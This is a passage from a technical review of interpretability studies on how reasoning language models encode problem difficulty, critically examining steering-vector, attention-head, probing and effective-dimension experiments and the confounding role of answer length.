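The 7B model behaves as Sheng and colleagues expect, but its 5.7% accuracy is suspiciously low. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Strong negative steering seems to do more than shorten the reasoning, and may prevent the model from giving a usable answer. The 14B model reasons less whether the vector is added or subtracted. The 1.5B model does better with the vector subtracted, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to long responses in which the model loses track of the instructions or hits the length limit.

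### The closing tag

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it writes the closing "think" tag. The model gives every candidate token a score called a logit and is more likely to choose tokens with higher logits. Sheng and colleagues found that subtracting the difficulty vector raises the closing tag's logit and adding the vector lowers it. The effect on this tag was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole response.

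The vector might therefore only advance or delay the closing tag. To test this, Sheng and colleagues multiplied the tag's logit directly, without changing the activations. Doubling it in the distilled 7B model cut the reasoning from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the final answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying it by 0.8 lengthened the reasoning to over 11,000 tokens on average, and the model gave no correct answers. They conclude that the change in the logit results from planning and does not cause it.

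This test is too crude to support that conclusion. If the tag's logit is 30 when the model would normally stop, multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 6 and makes the tag about 400 times less likely relative to the other tokens. A fairer test would add a small constant to the logit, chosen to match the average effect of steering. If that reproduced the changes in length and accuracy, we would not need to assume that the vector does anything else.

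Sheng and colleagues also describe the reasoning length as planned before the model starts to write. They found the vector in activations from before the first word, but they added it at every token, including the reasoning tokens. If the vector made the closing tag less likely at each token, it would lengthen the reasoning whether or not the model had a plan. Steering only the prompt tokens would test the claim about planning.

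### Steering a mathematics model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has no training on long reasoning traces, using the weights of a probe trained on the human difficulty of AMC problems. They varied the steering strength from −3 (easy) to +3 (hard). On MATH500, steering towards "easy" improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. It also shortened the output and led the model to write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" lengthened the output and lowered accuracy, especially on medium and hard problems, although a strength of +1 improved accuracy on hard problems.

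In one problem, some positive numbers sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216, and the task is to find how many numbers there could be. The answer is 64, since these sums are possible only if every number is 1.5. Both without steering and at +3, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. At −3, it gave a short solution with some code and answered 64.

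If loops like this are common, anything that prevents them will raise accuracy, even if it is unrelated to difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell warn that the effects may be specific to this model, and they report no comparison with random directions. Civelli and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that a difficulty direction can steer a model. The experiment supports that claim, but it isn't evidence that steering toward lower difficulty makes the model represent a problem as easier.

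Steering towards "hard" generally lengthened output in both studies, but they disagree about its effect on accuracy. The simplest explanation is that accuracy depends on what the extra tokens contain. In a distilled model, they usually contain further work and checking, which sometimes corrects a mistake, while in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they may contain repetition. Results from Sheng and colleagues' smallest model support this explanation. Its long responses on the program-output task tend to go wrong, and, like Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it does better there when steered towards "easy".

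### Rescaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues tried to find the parts of the model that carry the difficulty signal. Each attention head in a layer produces its own output, and the layer adds these outputs together after a linear transformation. To score head $i$, they set all the other heads to zero, took the resulting vector $z^{(i)}$ at the last prompt token, and measured its position along the direction $v$ that their probe had learned:

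$$s^{(i)} = \frac{z^{(i)} \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

An attention head's average score on level 9 problems minus its average on level 3 problems shows whether it favours hard or easy problems. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 favour easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 favour hard ones.

They then multiplied the outputs of the "hard" heads by 2 and those of the "easy" heads by 0.1, or the reverse. The probe's average estimate moved as intended at every level:

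| DeepMath level | No change | Towards easy | Towards hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty, but they used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the result. Multiplying a head's output by $\alpha$ changes the attention layer's total score along the probe's direction by $(\alpha - 1)s^{(i)}$, so rescaling heads with large scores changes the probe's estimate almost by construction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) steers along a scale of how demanding a question is, and also measures success by a probe's prediction. Such a prediction can show that a change persists inside the model, but not that it affects the answer.

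Another problem is that these heads are in the final layer. No later layer receives that layer's output, and later tokens can't attend to it, because attention uses the vectors that enter a layer. The output is used only to choose the next token, so if these heads do register difficulty, that information can affect the rest of the answer only through the tokens the model chooses.

*COMPASS* (2026), a method for improving reasoning by steering attention heads, chooses heads by how much they shift the logits of the next token, rather than by how well they separate two groups of activations. Heads that separate the groups well may have no effect on the output, or the opposite of the intended one.

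### The held-out check

Lee and colleagues also ran a better test, with separate problems for training the probe, choosing the heads and measuring the effect. A second probe, which had played no part in choosing the heads, measured the change in predicted difficulty. For comparison, they rescaled random heads and heads with similar activation sizes:

| Intended change | Heads | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distilled Qwen 7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
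|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (negative) | selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| | similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| | random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder (positive) | selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| | similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| | random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

The selected heads clearly beat both controls in only two of the six cases, lowering the difficulty estimates of the distilled model and of Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random heads lowered the estimate almost three times as much as the selected heads did. When the aim was to raise the distilled model's estimate, heads of similar size raised it more than twice as much as the selected heads did. These two results contradict the paper's claim that both controls had much weaker effects or effects in the opposite direction.

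In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the selected heads had lowered the original probe's estimate by 1.1 to 2.5, so most of that effect disappeared with a new probe. Lee and colleagues also identified the specialised heads most clearly in this model. They describe the pattern in Llama as insignificant, yet Llama does better on this test.

The effects on output length are also inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rescaling towards "easy" shortened answers by 108 tokens compared with no intervention. In the distilled model, rescaling in either direction gave shorter answers than rescaling heads of similar size, by 101 tokens towards "hard" and 49 towards "easy". In Llama, rescaling towards "hard" lengthened answers by 267 tokens compared with no intervention. All nine listed comparisons are statistically significant, but there are 18 possible comparisons (three models, two directions and three baselines),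 and the other nine may not be significant.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had the opposite result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rescaling towards "hard" shortened its answers by 14.5% on level 3 problems, from 809 to 692 tokens, and by 4.2% on level 5 problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model stops early when it represents a problem as difficult. That would be the opposite of what Sheng and colleagues found in reasoning models, and the two kinds of model may really differ. But final-layer heads directly affect the choice of each word, so rescaling them could change the length of an answer without changing the model's representation of difficulty.

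### Difficulty, intended length or style

Reasoning models write more when solving hard problems, so the difference between their average activations on hard and easy problems probably reflects whatever makes them write more, as well as difficulty.

Even a small overlap between difficulty and intended length could explain the steering results. Suppose the difficulty vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction $g$, of length 1, that controls when reasoning stops. Adding the vector moves the activation by 2 along $g$, which may be enough to delay the closing tag. Subtracting that part gives

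$$r_{\perp} = r - (r \cdot g)\,g$$

which still has a length of 9.8 and would separate easy from hard problems almost as well. If steering with $r_\perp$ no longer changed the length, the rest of the difficulty vector would have had no part in the effect.

Gjølbye and colleagues ran a test close to this one on the same distilled 7B model that Sheng and colleagues steered. They removed the parts of the activations and difficulty labels that could be linearly predicted from length, then trained a probe on the remainder. While the model reasoned about programming problems, they moved its activations by up to three standard deviations along the probe's direction. They also moved them by the same distance along a random direction and a direction perpendicular to the probe's. The average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in every condition, with no trend. The link between difficulty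 and the directness of the activations' path also showed no trend with steering strength.

This suggests that they removed the part of the difficulty vector that affects length, but other differences could explain the result. They steered at one layer instead of all of them, and on programming instead of mathematics. None of the three directions changed the length, so the steering may have been too weak. Testing Sheng and colleagues' vector in the same experiment, at the same size, would have shown whether steering at that strength can change the length at all.

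Gjølbye and colleagues also erased the difficulty signal by removing one predictive direction after another. On programming problems, three rounds reduced the share of variance in difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the link between difficulty and directness barely changed. They treat this as further evidence that the direction has no causal role. However, they erased the signal from saved activations after the model had finished, so the erasure couldn't affect the model's behavior. Removing three of 3,584 dimensions also barely changes the shape of a path.

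Steering along directions found for other purposes also changes response length. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steers along a direction linked to the model's confidence in an answer it has proposed. Steering toward more confidence shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0% and lowered accuracy on harder datasets. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME problems, for example, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but saved fewer tokens. Subtracting a difficulty vector has a similar effect, so it may raise the model's confidence in its first answer without lowering its estimate of the problem's difficulty.

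A random direction can also lengthen reasoning. *The Halt Vector* (2026) trained a model to reproduce a direction that makes it stop sooner, then repeated the training with two other directions of the same size. The one tied to an unrelated feature barely changed the output, but the random one made it longer, which the paper attributes to disruption of the model. Longer output after steering towards "hard" could therefore be a sign of damage. Shorter output that is still correct is better evidence that the model uses the difficulty direction. Sheng and colleagues provide such evidence by shortening the reasoning on level 1 MATH problems without lowering accuracy.

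A steering vector could also affect both accuracy and length by changing the response's opening words or format, without representing difficulty. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, steering towards "easy" made the model write code, and a model that computes its answers with code will often write less. *COMPASS* improves answers by making the model open with "To" and derive the result instead of stating it at once. Comparing responses with the same opening and the same amount of code would show how much of the effect remains.

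Experiments also need to report results separately for each kind of problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering seemed to raise a model's error rate from 5.3% to 30.3%. But the examples were of three types, with error rates of about 0%, 0% and 94% with or without steering. An equal mix of the three types therefore has an average error rate of about 31%, regardless of steering. A difficulty experiment could show the same false effect if it pools easy and hard problems in varying proportions.

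If a vector makes problems seem harder to the model, it should also change how the model rates their difficulty when asked, or how readily it passes them to a stronger model. These changes would be the most direct evidence, and changes in output length would then support the same conclusion.

### The component in the plots

All these experiments used probe directions, differences in means or attention heads. No published study appears to have intervened on PC2, the component Yang and colleagues used to score their clusters. Their suggestion that blurred clusters help explain overthinking therefore has not been tested directly.

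In the nearest work on overthinking, *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a single direction that represents a model's tendency to overthink, not the difficulty of the problem, and reduced overthinking by intervening along it. They restrict the intervention to a low-dimensional part of the activation space to keep out noise from the other dimensions, as the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) explains.

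*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a suitable method, which it applied to concepts such as temperature and colour. It fitted PCA to last-token activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance. It then moved one prompt's activation through the average positions of prompts with different values of the concept, such as colder and hotter temperatures, and measured how the model's next word changed.

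For difficulty, one could move an easy puzzle to the hard puzzles' average position on PC2 and leave every other component alone:

$$h' = h + (\bar{z}_{\text{hard}} - z)\,v_2$$

Here $z$ is the puzzle's own position along the component $v_2$. The arbitrary sign of $v_2$ makes no difference, because flipping it also flips the signs of both positions. If the two average positions are close together, the experiment should also include larger shifts, with shifts of the same size in random directions for comparison.

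If Yang and colleagues are right, shifting the activations for easy puzzles towards the easy side in a distilled model's later layers should shorten the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Layer 27, where they report the lowest silhouette scores, is probably too late for this test, because a change there may affect only the first word of the response. The test would have to use layers before that, where a change could still affect the rest of the reasoning.

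## How the signal changes while the model answers

Activations at the last prompt token can't show how the difficulty signal changes once the model starts to answer. In one instruction-tuned model, a probe's difficulty estimate stays roughly level until the end of the answer and then falls. In a distilled model, a related signal fades within about 30 tokens. Activations also spread over more dimensions during answers to hard problems, but much of that spread may occur because those answers are longer.

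### The probe's estimate during an answer

Lee and colleagues collected complete answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mathematics problems of varying difficulty. They cut each answer after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and applied their difficulty probe at each cut. The estimates changed little up to 75% and stayed higher for harder problems. At 100%, they were much lower. Lee and colleagues consider this logical because by then the model has solved the problem and no longer faces much difficulty.

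If the probe measured the work that remains, its estimate should fall gradually and already be lower at 75% of the answer than at the start. A sudden drop suggests an effect specific to the end of an answer, where the final layer has to predict that the text is over. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found a region of activation space linked to ending the reasoning. Pushing activations towards it shortened the reasoning, and pushing them away prolonged it. If the difficulty direction overlaps with the direction towards that region, the estimate would fall at the end of any answer, right or wrong. Cutting answers off just after the model first reaches its result, while it still has text to write, would help distinguish the two explanations.

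The steady part of the curve may also be due to the probe relying on topic. DeepMath's difficulty levels depend heavily on topic, and an answer about group theory uses group theory vocabulary throughout, so such a probe would give much the same estimate at every cut.

Lee and colleagues trained the probe only on activations from the end of the prompt, so applying it in the middle of an answer is questionable. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating activations from generated tokens as a simple extension of those from the prompt, because the model itself writes more and more of its context as it answers.

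### High difficulty and low entropy on numerals

Lee and colleagues also compared the probe's estimate with the model's next-token entropy at each token. In an answer to a level 9 problem, the estimate varied around 9, sometimes moving in the same direction as entropy and sometimes in the opposite direction. In another comparison, the estimate was high on numerals, while entropy was mostly close to zero when the model generated them.

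Entropy is low on a numeral when the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation, as it does after "12 × 3 =". That continuation may still be wrong, and a wrong number can spoil every later step. Lee and colleagues therefore think the probe's high estimates identify tokens that deserve attention.

The probe may instead be responding to numerals. If numerals lie far along its direction, it will give a high estimate for any number, including one in a trivial sum. Comparing the probe's estimates on numerals in answers to easy and hard problems would test this.

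The length of the activation vector is a less likely explanation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied four other models in *The Tell-Tale Norm* and found that longer vectors in the last quarter of the layers went with higher output entropy (Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.67). If the probe's estimate simply grew with vector length, low-entropy tokens would tend to get low estimates.

### A signal that fades within 32 tokens

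Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, followed a different signal through the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The data were 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each. At several points in an attempt, Bulut trained a probe on the latest activations to predict whether the final answer would be correct:

| Tokens written | AUROC, all problems together | AUROC within a problem |
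|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The two columns measure different abilities. AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and each such pair comes either from one problem or from two. If a share $\lambda$ of the pairs come from one problem, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

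A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so all pairs of attempts within a problem are tied and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. After four tokens, the probe does no better than this within a problem. Its overall AUROC of 0.849 therefore comes almost entirely from telling problems apart, which is a form of difficulty prediction. Bulut also scored each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem, which uses no activations and reaches an AUROC of 0.981.

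Bulut concludes that the latest token's activation retains a trace of the prompt that fades as the model writes. This seems to conflict with the steady estimates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's answers to the easier DeepMath problems averaged roughly 800 to 1,100 tokens, so the cut at 25% of an answer typically comes after more than 200 tokens. By that point, the signal in the distilled model has nearly disappeared.

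The two results may still be compatible. They come from different models, and DeepMath levels may be easier to read mid-answer because they are tied to topic. Estimates can also be higher on average for hard problems even if the estimate from a single token is a poor guide to any one problem's difficulty. Bulut's later scores are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.70 at 32 tokens.

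Gjølbye and colleagues found difficulty information in generated text after averaging over several attempts at each problem and adjusting for length. They trained probes at ten evenly spaced positions in the reasoning and at five layers. On programming problems, the best probe for each reasoning model explained 22% to 37% of the variance in difficulty, compared with about 4% for surface features of the prompt. These are the best scores across all the layers and positions tested, so they don't show that the signal lasts throughout the reasoning.

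An activation read during the answer could reveal how a particular attempt is going, unlike one read from the prompt. Bulut looked for this signal by subtracting each problem's average activation before training the probe. The AUROC within problems was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, three of the probes had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of those three problems, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first.

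### The dimension of one answer's path

Principal components can also describe how activations vary within a single answer. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, recorded the activation of every generated token at one layer. These activations form a path $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$ through activation space. PCA on the path gives variances $\nu_1 \geq \nu_2 \geq \dots$ along its principal components. The effective dimension is the smallest number of components that captures at least a share $\rho$ of the total variance:

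$$d_\rho = \min\left\{k : \frac{\nu_1 + \dots + \nu_k}{\sum_j \nu_j} \geq \rho\right\}$$

For variances of 6, 3 and 1, the first two components capture 90% of the total, so the effective dimension is 2 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 3 at $\rho = 0.95$. Masoomi and colleagues prove that the effective dimension is highest when the variance is the same in every direction. With ten equal variances, for example, it takes nine components to reach 90%.

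They tested the measure on 86 problems from MATH500, half at level 1 and half at level 5, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote three answers to each problem, with a limit of 1,200 tokens. A classifier then predicted the level from the effective dimension at $\rho = 0.90$, 0.95 and 0.99:

| Model | Layer | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18 of 24 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.97 |
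| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 of 28 | 0.94 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.92–0.99 |

The researchers fixed the layer in advance at three quarters of the model's depth, so they couldn't pick the layer with the highest score. Layers at about 50% and 89% of the depth gave scores within 0.01 of those at the chosen layer. However, the AUROC is probably higher than it would be for neighbouring difficulty levels, because levels 2 to 4 were left out.

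An earlier version of the paper reported the AUROC for every layer of the 0.5B model, which rose from 0.81 at layer 0 to 0.93 at layer 21. The score at layer 0 is surprisingly high, given that activations there still mostly reflect which token is at each position. A high dimension at that layer may mean little more than that the answer contains many different tokens, as long answers usually do.

### How much of the dimension is length?

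A path of $n$ activations can have at most $n-1$ components with nonzero variance. As an extreme case, suppose that all the activations have the same length and are at right angles to one another. After centring, the variance is equal along $n-1$ components, so

$$d_\rho = \lceil \rho\,(n-1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At $\rho = 0.95$, an answer of 101 tokens has an effective dimension of 95, and an answer of 401 tokens has one of 380. The dimension quadruples although each new token is exactly as different from the others as before. Real activations are far more alike than this, but longer answers still have more chances to vary in new directions.

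Masoomi and colleagues checked whether the token limit could explain their result. Between 11% and 16% of the answers to hard problems reached the limit, compared with at most 2.3% for easy ones. After they excluded these answers, the average effective dimension at $\rho = 0.95$ was still 53, 76 and 119 components higher for hard problems in the three models. This rules out the cut-off answers as the cause, but the remaining answers to hard problems may still be longer than those to easy ones.

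They also tried the participation ratio, which gives less weight to small components:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \nu_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \nu_j^2}$$

The participation ratio for variances of 6, 3 and 1 is 100/46, or about 2.2. Hard problems had higher participation ratios too, but only by 2.5, 4.1 and 5.4. Most of the difference in effective dimension therefore seems to lie in many low-variance directions, where extra tokens would probably add most.

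Gjølbye and colleagues measured the effective dimension at $\rho = 0.9$ directly against length, using activations from every tenth token. They correlated it with difficulty before and after removing what the logarithm of the token count predicts. These are the typical correlations for each group of models:

| Problems | Models | Raw | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | reasoning | 0.65 | 0.18 |
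| Programming | instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Satisfiability | reasoning | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Satisfiability | instruction-tuned | 0.07 | −0.26 |

In the reasoning models, length accounts for most of the link on programming problems and all of it on satisfiability problems. The results for mathematics were mixed in both groups, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect in Masoomi and colleagues' MATH problems comes from length. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a hard problem makes a model try several methods, its answer becomes both longer and more varied, and the adjustment attributes the shared part of the effect to length.

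The raw result also depends on how dimension is defined. Gjølbye and colleagues tried a second measure, based on each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours on the path. For reasoning models on programming problems, this measure had a raw correlation of −0.41 with difficulty, which would mean that harder problems have lower-dimensional paths. After adjustment for length, the correlation was 0.03.

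Comparing the same number of tokens from every answer, such as the first 200, would be a simple way to control for answer length. Masoomi and colleagues used fixed limits of 64, 128 and 200 tokens to predict whether an answer would be correct, but not to predict difficulty. They also predicted correctness from the first 20% of each answer, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 in the three models. A fixed percentage doesn't control for length, because 20% of a long answer is more tokens than 20% of a short one.

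Those predictions may rest largely on difficulty. If a model solved 90% of the level 1 problems and 50% of the level 5 problems, the level alone would predict success with an AUROC of 0.74. The predictors include the activation of the first generated token, and Bulut's results suggest that information about the problem is still easy to read there. Using the whole answer raised the AUROCs only to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90, as one would expect if most of the useful information were available from the start.

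### Position among prompts and spread within an answer

Effective dimension and the clustering plots both use PCA, but they describe different things:

| | Clustering plots | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Each point is | one problem | one token of an answer |
| Result for each problem | a position on a component | a number of components |
| When it is available | before the answer | once there is text to analyse |
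| Length that can mislead | the prompt's | the answer's |

Adding the same vector to every activation in an answer would move the whole path but leave its effective dimension unchanged, because PCA subtracts the average first. An easy and a hard puzzle could therefore start at the same place in a plot and have answers with very different effective dimensions, while two prompts far apart in the plot could have answers with the same effective dimension.

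A higher effective dimension on hard problems neither supports nor contradicts the finding that difficulty clusters blur in distilled models. Masoomi and colleagues tested no distilled models, and Gjølbye and colleagues found only a weak link between effective dimension and difficulty in reasoning models after adjusting for length. Measuring effective dimension and cluster blurring on the same Knights and Knaves puzzles, with a fixed number of tokens from each answer, would show whether the models with the most blurred clusters also respond less to difficulty once they start generating an answer.
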